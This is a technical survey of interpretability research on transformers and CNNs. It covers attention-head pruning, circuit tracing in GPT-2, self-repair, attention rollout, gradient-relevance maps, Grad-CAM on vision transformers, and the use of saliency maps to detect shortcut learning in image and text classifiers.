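Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in an English-to-French translation transformer and in a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, without retraining either model. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The full translation model scored 36.05. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part that processes the English sentence, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed one at a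 time, and four of those removals raised it. No removal lowered the score by more than 0.53 points.

Michel and colleagues then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In BERT, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 percentage points, and none of the changes were significant. The translation model was less robust. Keeping only one head in its last layer of attention from the French output to the English input lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

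Removing many heads from across the network was also more harmful than the single-head results suggest. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by multiplying each head's output by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that output, then averaging the size of the result over many examples. Starting with the lowest-ranked heads, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond that, performance fell sharply, so the models could not lose most of their heads at once, even though most heads could be removed individually.

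Some heads even seemed to do harm. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in fine-tuned BERT by giving them uniform attention weights. On every task they tried, disabling certain heads raised the score. Disabling a single head raised it by at most 1.2 percentage points, on detecting paraphrases. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from disabling all 12 heads in the first layer on RTE, a task where the model judges whether one text follows from another.

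The true gains are probably smaller, because these are the best results among many heads, layers and tasks, and RTE was the smallest of the seven datasets. But picking the best results can't explain all of the improvement, since disabling a random head also raised scores on average on RTE and the paraphrase task. The fine-tuned models may have learned some patterns from these small datasets that didn't help on new examples.

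The same experiments show why a clear attention pattern is weak evidence that a head matters. The two semantic-role heads were dispensable, but two other heads mattered both for RTE and for rating how similar two sentences are. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the attention maps of these other heads had high weights on words that occurred in both sentences. Matching words is a crude strategy, but it probably works well on these tasks.

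### Which heads survive pruning

Removing heads and then letting the model adapt gives a different picture. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German and French, with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the English. They multiplied each head's output by a gate that could close completely. They then continued training the English-to-Russian models to minimise

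translation error + λ · (expected number of open gates)

A larger λ closes more gates. Voita and colleagues let the encoder's other weights adapt during this training, but they froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it could not compensate for the closed heads.

When Voita and colleagues pruned all but 10 of the 48 encoder heads while continuing to train the model, its score on news and similar text fell by 0.15 BLEU points. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. The sharp drop that Michel and colleagues found is compatible with these results because they zeroed heads without retraining, which tests how much the model currently relies on those heads, not whether it can learn to work without them. Voita and colleagues also pruned only encoder heads here, and their other tests showed that attention from the output to the input was harder to prune.

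Before pruning, researchers had identified heads that attend to neighbouring words, heads that follow grammatical relations and one head that attends to the rarest words in a sentence. A model trained on subtitles still had all three kinds of head after it was pruned to 17 encoder heads. When fewer heads remained, some took on additional functions. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to follow grammatical relations. A surviving head may therefore have a different function than it had in the original model.

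Heads with clear attention patterns were often important in these models, and those that attend to neighbouring words were among the most important. The rare-word head was an exception. Its largest attention weight was low on average, so someone looking for sharp lines in an attention map could easily have missed it, yet a method that traces contributions back from the output ranked it far above the other heads in its layer.

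Models may still benefit from having spare heads during training. When Voita and colleagues trained models from scratch with as few heads as their pruned models, the translations were worse than those of the pruned models. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also finds spare heads in a simplified mathematical model, where about one head per hidden feature is enough after training.

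### From an attention pattern to a tested explanation

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) combined attention maps with interventions to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the model gave it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences.

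The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the prediction. One head at a time, they replaced the head's direct contribution with its contribution for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Three heads stood out for raising the score of the correct name. At the final "to", these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to.

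To test whether certain heads copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head had put all its attention on the name. For these heads, which they called *name movers*, the same name was among the five highest-scoring predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads also attended to names but lowered those names' scores. An attention map alone can't distinguish these two heads from name movers.

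Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attended more to "Mary" than to "John". Four earlier heads attended from the final "to" to the second "John", so they guessed that these heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. To test this, they replaced what the four heads send to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as predicted.

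If the model finds the answer by avoiding repeated names, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should make it choose wrongly more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%. A similar sentence about John lowered the share to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

The full explanation has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the other heads with their averages, the model kept 87% of its usual gap between the scores of the two names. They computed these averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages from the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is repeated. However, when they searched for weak points, they found groups of heads whose removal affected the 26-head version and the full model very differently, so the explanation leaves out some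 of what the model does.

Yamagiwa and colleagues later recovered some of these connections by comparing the heads' weight matrices, without running the model on any sentences. They also warn against treating a head's label as a complete description. For example, one of the two heads that lower a name's score also behaves like a head that continues repeated sequences.

### When other parts make up for the loss

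Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers, but the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers identified eight of these *backup name movers*. Four already resembled name movers before the removal, while the others behaved in various ways. An ordinary ablation test would have suggested the name movers hardly matter.

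Redundancy can hide a head's role. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, removing just one changes nothing. Testing heads one at a time would therefore make both look useless, even though removing both would make the answer wrong. Researchers can detect this by removing groups of heads with similar functions, but there are too many possible groups to test them all.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer is ablated in a language model recalling facts, another layer compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single heads by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right word's score with the drop in that score after ablation. If a head contributes 2 but the score falls by only 0.5, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this *self-repair*,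 but it was incomplete, so ablation still had a small effect.

Removing a head may lower the right answer's score by less than the head added, even if no backup component has become active. This can happen when a later component was already counteracting the head. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score and a later component always subtracts half of what that head adds, for a net gain of 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4.

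In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general happens because later components oppose the signal. They gradually weakened and then reversed a signal in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, whereas an opposing component should respond in proportion to every change. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

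This is good evidence that much apparent compensation is a steady opposing effect. It is weaker evidence that this effect explains all self-repair, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words related to truth or falsity. In the indirect-object example, their account fitted only seven of the ten heads they could test.

### Interventions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also begun to use heads to control what a model produces. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Basile and colleagues that labels heads by the words they tend to produce. Suppressing 32 heads related to toxic language reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, much more than suppressing random heads did. Removing heads related to countries worsened answers to geography questions but not to questions on other subjects, which suggests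 that these heads are fairly specialised.

In another experiment, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the outputs of colour-related heads in a model that describes images, and the model stopped mentioning colours. This shows that the heads can control the model's use of colour words, but not how much the model normally depends on those heads, because reversing a head's output is a stronger change than removing it.

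In *Pruning as a Lens*, Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They left the remaining heads unchanged and retrained the rest of the network. A version that started with 144 heads classified 82.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly with 48 heads left and 75.4% with 6. But 6 randomly chosen heads reached 62.5%, so much of the remaining accuracy came from retraining the other weights rather than from choosing the right heads.

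Which heads survived pruning also depended on how the researchers retrained the network. In repeated runs that each kept 24 heads, the same 20 heads survived every time when they trained the network on image labels, but only 2 did when they trained it to imitate the original network. Surviving one round of pruning is therefore weak evidence that a head is essential.

Książek and colleagues also found heads, which they call *routers*, whose visualisations show a nearly uniform background with a few isolated spots, sometimes outside the main object. Removing these heads from a pruned, fine-tuned model reduced its accuracy, even though their patterns look like noise. The size of such losses is weak evidence of how much the heads matter in the original network, because pruning had already removed the heads that might have compensated. In one model with only 12 heads left, zeroing a single head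 cut accuracy by 53.6%.

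## Tracing attention through many layers and adding gradients

Removing a head shows whether a model depends on it, but not which words or image patches the head's information came from. Attention in the later layers connects mixtures of tokens, so researchers have to trace a prediction back through all the layers to the input.

### How much tokens mix in BERT

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of each original word remains in its token. For each token in each layer of BERT, they computed the gradient of the token's vector with respect to every input token. They then divided the size of each gradient by the sum of the sizes to get each input token's share.

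In 408 examples averaging 58 tokens, a token's own input had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An even split over 58 tokens would give each input about 1.7%, so a token's own input still counts for more than most others. But for 30% of tokens in the last two layers, some other input had a larger share.

A token can remain recognisable after mixing, even though most of what influences it comes from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover a token's input numbers from its final numbers, then picked the closest input token in the same example. This was the correct token 93% of the time.

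In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) show how mixing can mislead someone who reads attention weights. They computed the same kind of gradient shares for single heads, first with respect to the tokens that enter a head's own layer. These shares had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights in 90% of heads. Heads in the first layers drew mostly on preceding tokens, and most heads in later layers drew on following ones.

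When Pascual and colleagues traced the heads' outputs back to the original words, this difference largely disappeared after layer 4. By then, the following tokens already contained information from the preceding words, so a late head that puts little attention on those words still receives plenty of information from them.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine the attention weights of all layers. The simpler one, *attention rollout*, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. For each layer, it averages the heads into one matrix W, with a row for each token that the layer updates. To account for the residual connection, it mixes W equally with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

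A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

It then multiplies the adjusted matrices, from the top layer L down to the first:

Rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Each row of the result gives the share of every input token in one token's final-layer representation. For a classifier that reads only [CLS], the [CLS] row is the explanation.

Take two tokens and two layers, with W₁ = [[0.2, 0.8], [0.4, 0.6]] and W₂ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0, 1]]. The adjusted matrices are A₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]] and A₂ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0, 1]], and their product is

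A₂ · A₁ = [[0.52, 0.48], [0.2, 0.8]]

The first token draws 0.48 from the second, compared with 0.4 in the top layer alone. The information can take two routes. It can move to the first token in layer 1 and stay there, which contributes 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, or it can stay at the second token in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Multiplying the matrices adds up all such routes for any number of layers.

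Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key". They replaced one word at a time with a token for unknown words and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. These changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the top layer's raw attention weights and 0.71 with the rollout scores.

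The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, after fine-tuning to judge whether a text is favourable. Raw attention had a correlation of 0.09 with gradients, and rollout had 0.13. Using gradients as the reference explains only part of this drop, since rollout's correlation with gradients in the verb model was 0.54. Rollout's success on a small model with a simple task is therefore weak evidence of how well it explains BERT.

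### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, *attention flow*, treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between a final token and an input token. The narrowest pipe limits each route, and routes that share a pipe split its capacity.

In the two-layer example, up to 0.4 can flow between the first final token and the second input token through the first middle token, and up to 0.2 through the second, for a total of 0.6. The maximum for the first input token is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. These maximums are upper limits, not shares, and they add up to 1.4 because each is calculated with the full capacity of every pipe available.

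In the verb model, flow agreed with the word replacements about as well as rollout did (0.70 against 0.71) and agreed better with gradients (0.61 against 0.54). Flow tends to spread importance over several tokens, making it harder to single out one word. It is also slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

### What rollout leaves out

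Rollout produces the same map for an input regardless of which class the user wants to explain. The map also has no negative values. If a word raises the score through one route and lowers it by the same amount through another, the two effects should cancel, but rollout adds them as if both were positive.

Because rollout ignores value vectors, it can give [SEP] a large share even though that token contributes little. It also omits the feed-forward layers and gives the residual connection a weight of one half, regardless of the actual sizes of the residual and the attention output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for how the model's hidden states change.

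Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text has more than 64 tokens, different sets of attention weights can produce exactly the same output, because an attention head in BERT outputs only 64 numbers per token. They subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest *effective attention*. The large peak on [SEP] in the middle layers then disappeared, which fits the no-op explanation. Abnar and Zuidema suggest using effective attention in rollout. They also warn that in models that generate text from left to right, rollout is biased toward the first tokens, since all later tokens can attend to them.

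### Making attention maps class-specific

The gradients that Grad-CAM uses can supply the missing class and sign. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combines them with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, an older method that divides a network's output among its internal values. This method assigns a relevance of 1 to the chosen class and passes it backwards. Each value receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the values above it, and the total stays at 1. Chefer and colleagues count only positive products of a value and its weight, to avoid problems with negative values.

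Residual connections need a special rule because the two lists of numbers they add may almost cancel out. For example, if 1,000 and −999 are added and their sum has a relevance of 1, proportional division gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999. These still total 1, but such large values can keep growing over many layers. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevances so that each list receives between zero and the whole total, or about half each in this example. They apply the same correction where attention weights multiply value vectors, because proportional division doesn't preserve the total there.

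For each layer, they then replace rollout's adjusted matrix with

Ā = I + average over heads of (G ⊙ R)⁺

G contains the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight, and R contains the relevance of each weight. The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied, and the plus sign means that negative products are set to zero. As in rollout, the map is the [CLS] row of the product of the matrices across layers.

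If two weights have relevances of 0.3 and 0.2 and gradients of 2 and −1, the products are 0.6 and −0.2, and the method keeps only the positive one. Each class has its own gradients, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" can differ on a picture that contains both. However, like Grad-CAM after its ReLU, each map shows only evidence for its class, not evidence against it.

### How much gradients and relevance help

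Chefer and colleagues compared heatmap methods on a vision transformer, ViT-base, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They erased between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring, and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. They also compared the maps with object outlines in another 4,276 images.

| Method | Hottest pixels first (lower is better) | Coldest pixels first (higher is better) | Pixels matching the outline |
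|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation with the older rules | 41.94 | 43.49 | 51.09% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 64.44% |
| Attention in the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84% |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54% |
| Relevance of the last layer's attention | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31% |
| Gradients and relevance across layers | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70% |

The combined method scored best on all three measures, though its lead over rollout in the erasure tests was modest. The outline test measures how well a map covers the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The same applies to a test on BERT, where the combined method agreed best with the words people had marked as the reasons for a film review's verdict.

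Most of the improvement came from the gradients and relevance, not from tracing them through the layers. Using the last layer alone gave an area of 18.01 in the hottest-first test, better than rollout over all 12 layers. Using a layer close to the input gave 27.33.

The Grad-CAM result is weak evidence against the method, because Chefer and colleagues applied it to the attention weights of [CLS] in the last layer, while most people who use Grad-CAM on a vision transformer apply it to the patch tokens.

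### Later rules and simpler combinations

According to Eshghi and colleagues, Chefer's group later extended relevance propagation to models that combine images with text and to encoder-decoder models. The approach requires access to the model's internals and careful tracking of relevance through each type of component, whereas standard software computes gradients automatically. Researchers are still looking for rules that require less computation, as in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026).

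Other methods combine attention weights directly with gradients, without relevance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested three of them in its breast MRI study. With attention masking, the deletion area (lower is better) was 0.336 for Gradient Attention Rollout, 0.412 for Grad-SAM and about 0.45 for GMAR, compared with 0.413 for plain rollout. Adding gradients therefore helped a lot in Gradient Attention Rollout, made almost no difference in Grad-SAM and gave a worse result than plain rollout in GMAR.

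As with Grad-CAM, the benefit seems to come from using class information. Averaging Gradient Attention Rollout's maps over the three classes raised its area to 0.409, almost the same as plain rollout's. Averaging GMAR's maps hardly changed its score, so its poor result is unsurprising.

A developer can also build class-specific attention into the model. Eshghi and colleagues describe MCTformer, which has a separate class token for each class. The attention from each token to the patches gives a map for that class. This method requires training a new model, so it can't explain one already in use.

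### Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer

ViT-base splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches and adds a [CLS] token. Each token is a list of 768 numbers. To apply Grad-CAM, the user leaves out [CLS] and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid that matches the layout of the patches in the image. Each of the 768 positions then gives one grid of values, which Grad-CAM treats as a feature map.

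The choice of layer for Grad-CAM matters more in a vision transformer than in a CNN. ViT-base's classifier takes only the final [CLS] token as input. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens can no longer affect [CLS], so their gradients are all zero and the Grad-CAM map is blank. Chefer and colleagues point out this problem for the model's final output. The user has to choose an earlier point, such as the patch tokens that enter the last attention layer.

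This may explain a failure in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, which applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer of a small vision transformer trained to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. In the example shown, the map was blank. Grad-CAM's deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.492, compared with 0.480 for a random order and 0.221 for rollout. The study attributes this to a mismatch between Grad-CAM and the architecture. But if the researchers used the layer's output, zero gradients would explain the blank map, and applying Grad-CAM at an earlier point might have worked.

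Grad-CAM's failure on the wafer data was not specific to transformers. It also did no better than a random order on the study's two CNNs, scoring 0.486 against 0.498 on one and 0.544 against 0.508 on the other.

Rollout's success also depended on how the test replaced pixels. Its deletion area, where lower is better, rose from 0.221 to 0.693 when the test used a blurred version of the image instead of zeros. With zeros, RISE did better than rollout, at 0.093. RISE covers random parts of the image and records the model's outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals, but it ran the model 4,000 times per image.

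### Why the heatmaps can be less reliable

Even at a suitable layer, mixing information across positions weakens the link between a heatmap cell and the pixels under it. In a CNN, a cell's receptive field is wide but centred on the cell, whereas any patch in a vision transformer can draw information from any other patch in every layer. High values in the top left of a transformer's heatmap may therefore come from evidence in the bottom right.

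Grad-CAM's averaging is a problem here too. [CLS] weights each patch differently when it collects information in the last attention layer, so the gradients differ from patch to patch. Averaging them discards much of the information about which patches [CLS] relied on.

In some large vision transformers, a few background tokens also have much larger activations than the others. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by these activations, so a patch of empty sky can become the hottest cell in the heatmap even if the class score hardly depends on it.

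Despite these problems, Grad-CAM had the best insertion area in the breast MRI study, which used the vision transformer DINOv3. It scored 0.637, compared with 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout, 0.583 for HiResCAM and 0.505 for a random order. Grad-CAM may have beaten HiResCAM because averaging the gradients also removes noise.

How a transformer produces its answer may matter more than whether it uses attention. Swin, a transformer that merges neighbouring patches between stages, has no class token and averages the final grid before classifying. Its patches therefore reach the classifier directly, as in a CNN with global average pooling. On photographs of industrial products, Swin's deletion area (lower is better) was 0.509 with Grad-CAM and 0.709 with RISE. For the ordinary vision transformer, RISE did better, with 0.656 against 0.770 for rollout. On the wafers, however, Swin's final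 grid had only 2 by 2 cells, and Grad-CAM barely beat a random order (0.440 against 0.475).

### A comparison on lung scans

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM on four CNNs and ViT-base. The networks classified 1,190 CT slices from 110 people as normal, benign or malignant. ViT-base reached 89% accuracy, and the CNNs ranged from 83% to 88%.

The paper's abstract reports that Grad-CAM works well on most of the CNNs and is much less faithful on the vision transformer, but the results describe almost the reverse. In the maps Panboonyuen discusses for ten slices, ViT-base located the malignant areas most precisely, although it highlighted the background in one normal scan. The two ResNets gave diffuse maps, DenseNet161 often highlighted the edges of the picture, and EfficientNet-B0 found some tumours and missed others.

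The paper defines three measures that could have settled the matter: the heatmap's overlap with the tumour, the drop in the class score after masking the hot regions, and the agreement between maps from repeated training runs. But it gives no values for any of them. It also defines Grad-CAM only for a convolutional layer, without explaining which part of ViT-base it used.

The study is therefore not good evidence that Grad-CAM is either more or less faithful on vision transformers. DenseNet161's maps may even be accurate if, as Panboonyuen suspects, the network learned a shortcut from the edges of the scans.

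### Transformers that keep patches separate

Another approach is to prevent the mixing in the first place. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, redesigned the vision transformer so that its patches don't exchange information through attention. In each layer, only [CLS] collects information from the patches, while the feed-forward layer processes each patch by itself and skips [CLS]:

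new [CLS] = old [CLS] + attention from [CLS] to the patches

new patch = old patch + feed-forward(old patch)

The final [CLS] token is then a sum of vectors, one for each patch in each layer, plus some constants that the method divides evenly among the patches. Applying the classifier to each patch's part gives a heatmap whose values add up to the class score, much as in CAM. Jeanneret and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy to get this heatmap.

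The patches still affect one another indirectly because the attention weights must add up to 1, so a patch that receives more attention leaves less for the rest. The heatmap shows how much each patch contributed to the score for that picture, but removing a patch could change the score by a different amount. The network also merges neighbouring patches between some layers to improve its accuracy. The method then divides the merged patch's contribution equally among the original patches, which removes some of the finest detail from the heatmap.

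## Using the maps to find shortcuts and errors

A heatmap that is only roughly faithful can still help with debugging. A developer can use it to guess what the model relies on, then test that guess by changing the images or the training data.

### Doctors and nurses

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues took the top 250 pictures each for "doctor" and "nurse" from a popular image search engine and fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell the two apart. The model did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its accuracy on the test set was only 82%.

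The Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted people's faces and hair. The model had also labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, so it seemed to have learned a gender stereotype. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With equal numbers of doctors and nurses, a model that used only gender would be right on 85.5% of such pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model, which then reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

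The maps alone did not establish that the model used gender, since a map could also highlight a head because of a surgical cap. The pattern of errors and the skewed data made gender the most likely explanation, and the improvement after rebalancing supports it. Sorting the errors by gender would probably have revealed the same problem without a heatmap, but only if someone had already thought to check gender.

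### From a map to a fix

A developer can follow much the same procedure with other models:

1. Draw a random sample of failures and match each one with a success from the same class. A shortcut gives the right answer most of the time, so it should show up in the successes too.
2. For each failure, map both the class the model predicted and the true class. When Selvaraju and colleagues did this for VGG-16's mistakes on ImageNet, some failures came from ambiguous pictures and labels, so not every error is a fault in the model.
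3. Look for a region or word that recurs, and count how often it does.
4. Write down a hypothesis specific enough to fail, such as "the model labels people as nurses when they have long hair".
5. Edit the inputs. Remove the feature from some images, add it to others, and make an edit of the same size elsewhere as a control.
6. If the hypothesis holds, balance the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label, and retrain.
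7. Measure accuracy on new data, separately for inputs with and without the feature. Then redraw the maps, because the new model may have found a different shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure the result of the editing test with a *spurious score*. They take images that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the suspected class, add the feature, and calculate the fraction that switch to that class. If 180 of 200 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" after someone pastes in a hospital tag, the score is 0.9. They count a model as relying on the feature if its score is above 0.85, and as clean if it is below 0.1. A developer who already has a feature in mind can run this test without a heatmap.

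### Software and common mistakes

Two free libraries for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, provide most of the code needed. pytorch-grad-cam offers Grad-CAM and many of its variants, including HiResCAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and LayerCAM. Captum, from Meta, covers a wider range of methods, including integrated gradients for text. Unless the user chooses a class, pytorch-grad-cam maps the class with the highest score. It rescales every map to between 0 and 1, whereas Captum's version of Grad-CAM returns the raw values and keeps the negative ones unless the user asks for a ReLU.

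Both libraries require the user to name a layer. A poor choice, such as an early layer of a CNN or the output of a vision transformer's last layer, usually produces a misleading or blank map instead of an error message.

Another common mistake is to judge a model by a few chosen pictures. The paper on *FLIFuse*, a pneumonia classifier published in October 2026, presents Grad-CAM maps for a handful of "representative samples" and concludes that the regions the model uses agree well with the typical signs of each type of pneumonia. A handful of maps cannot show how often that agreement fails. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues that successful debugging depends crucially on the choice of images, so a test of an explanation method should also cover how people choose them.

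### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Rescaling can also hide evidence, as a study of pneumonia detection shows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a CNN on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% did. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it (0.5 is chance).

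The CNN's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Ranking the images from the two training hospitals by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so a model could do well on them by recognising the hospital.

Zech and colleagues trained another CNN to test how easy it was to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its CAM heatmaps for individual images highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right.

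But these maps were normalised to show only the most influential regions. On average, 35.7 of the 49 grid cells were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A developer who trusted the normalised maps might cover the tokens and think the problem was solved, even though the hospital could still be identified from most of the image.

The maps also come from the network that identifies hospitals, not the one that detects pneumonia. Zech and colleagues got better evidence about the pneumonia models by experimenting with the training data. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases, keeping the overall rate at 5%.

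| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did at the hospitals they were trained on. When those hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was almost the same in Indiana as it was there. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the models used the hospital as a shortcut.

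Looking at the images themselves can also reveal a shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays, and it made no mistakes. When they examined the images by hand, they found that the emergency department used another manufacturer's machines and that its images were stored with black and white reversed.

Researchers have found similar shortcuts in other image classifiers. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) cites a COVID-19 detector that relied on medical devices or lettering in the X-ray. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two melanoma classifiers with the same AUC of 0.85. Grad-CAM and SHAP, which estimates the contribution of each part of the input, suggested that one classifier relied on the dark corners of the photographs.

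Maps are especially useful in a case like this because the test scores gave no reason to prefer either model. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner point out in *Right for the Wrong Reason* (2023) that performance figures can easily fail to reveal a shortcut when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

### Shortcuts in text

A text classifier can learn that an exclamation mark means a favourable review, or that "not" means one sentence contradicts another. *ExSum* (2022) uses these examples to explain what a saliency map would have to show to reveal such a shortcut. A high score for the exclamation mark in one review is not enough, because using the shortcut means that the model is likely to rely on exclamation marks wherever they occur. A developer could test this by adding exclamation marks to a few hundred unfavourable reviews and counting how many predictions change.

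Kovaleva and colleagues found two attention heads in BERT that mattered on two sentence-pair tasks. These heads put high weights on words that occurred in both sentences, so the fine-tuned models may have partly relied on matching words as a shortcut.

One could test whether the models rely on matching words by giving them pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". These share every word, but neither follows from the other, so a model that relies on matching words should get them wrong.

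It is hard to recommend one method for finding such shortcuts. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text classifiers and found that how well a saliency method detected them depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

### Tests with a planted fault

Published debugging stories are mostly successes, so they provide little evidence of how often maps fail to reveal a problem. Researchers can measure this by training a model with a known fault and checking whether the maps show it.

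In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN to distinguish birds from dogs on images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The CNN could tell empty skies from empty forests 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. They compared maps from 15 saliency methods, not including Grad-CAM, with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal.

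Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to the ideal map, where 1 means identical, and the other two scored below 0.08. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a second reference map. But this reference incorporated the method's own map of the empty background, so a high score mainly shows that adding an animal did not change the map much. Most of the methods did highlight the backgrounds, though less cleanly than one might infer from the higher scores.

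The maps did not help find wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the maps for a mislabelled image with the maps for the same image from a model that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. High similarity is unsurprising because a dog labelled "bird" is still in the same part of the picture.

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays, from which a model had to estimate the stage of bone growth. They pasted the tag "MGH" onto all the pre-puberty images so that a model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. They then took maps from a model that relied on the tag and from a clean model that did not, and compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag.

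| Method | Similarity when the model uses the tag | Similarity when the model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model used it, but they also largely marked it when the model did not. Guided backpropagation performed best when the model used the tag and worst when it did not. With dog photographs, the gradient maps looked slightly more like the ideal map for the clean model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). The tag's sharp edges may explain this, since gradient maps can highlight edges even in untrained networks.

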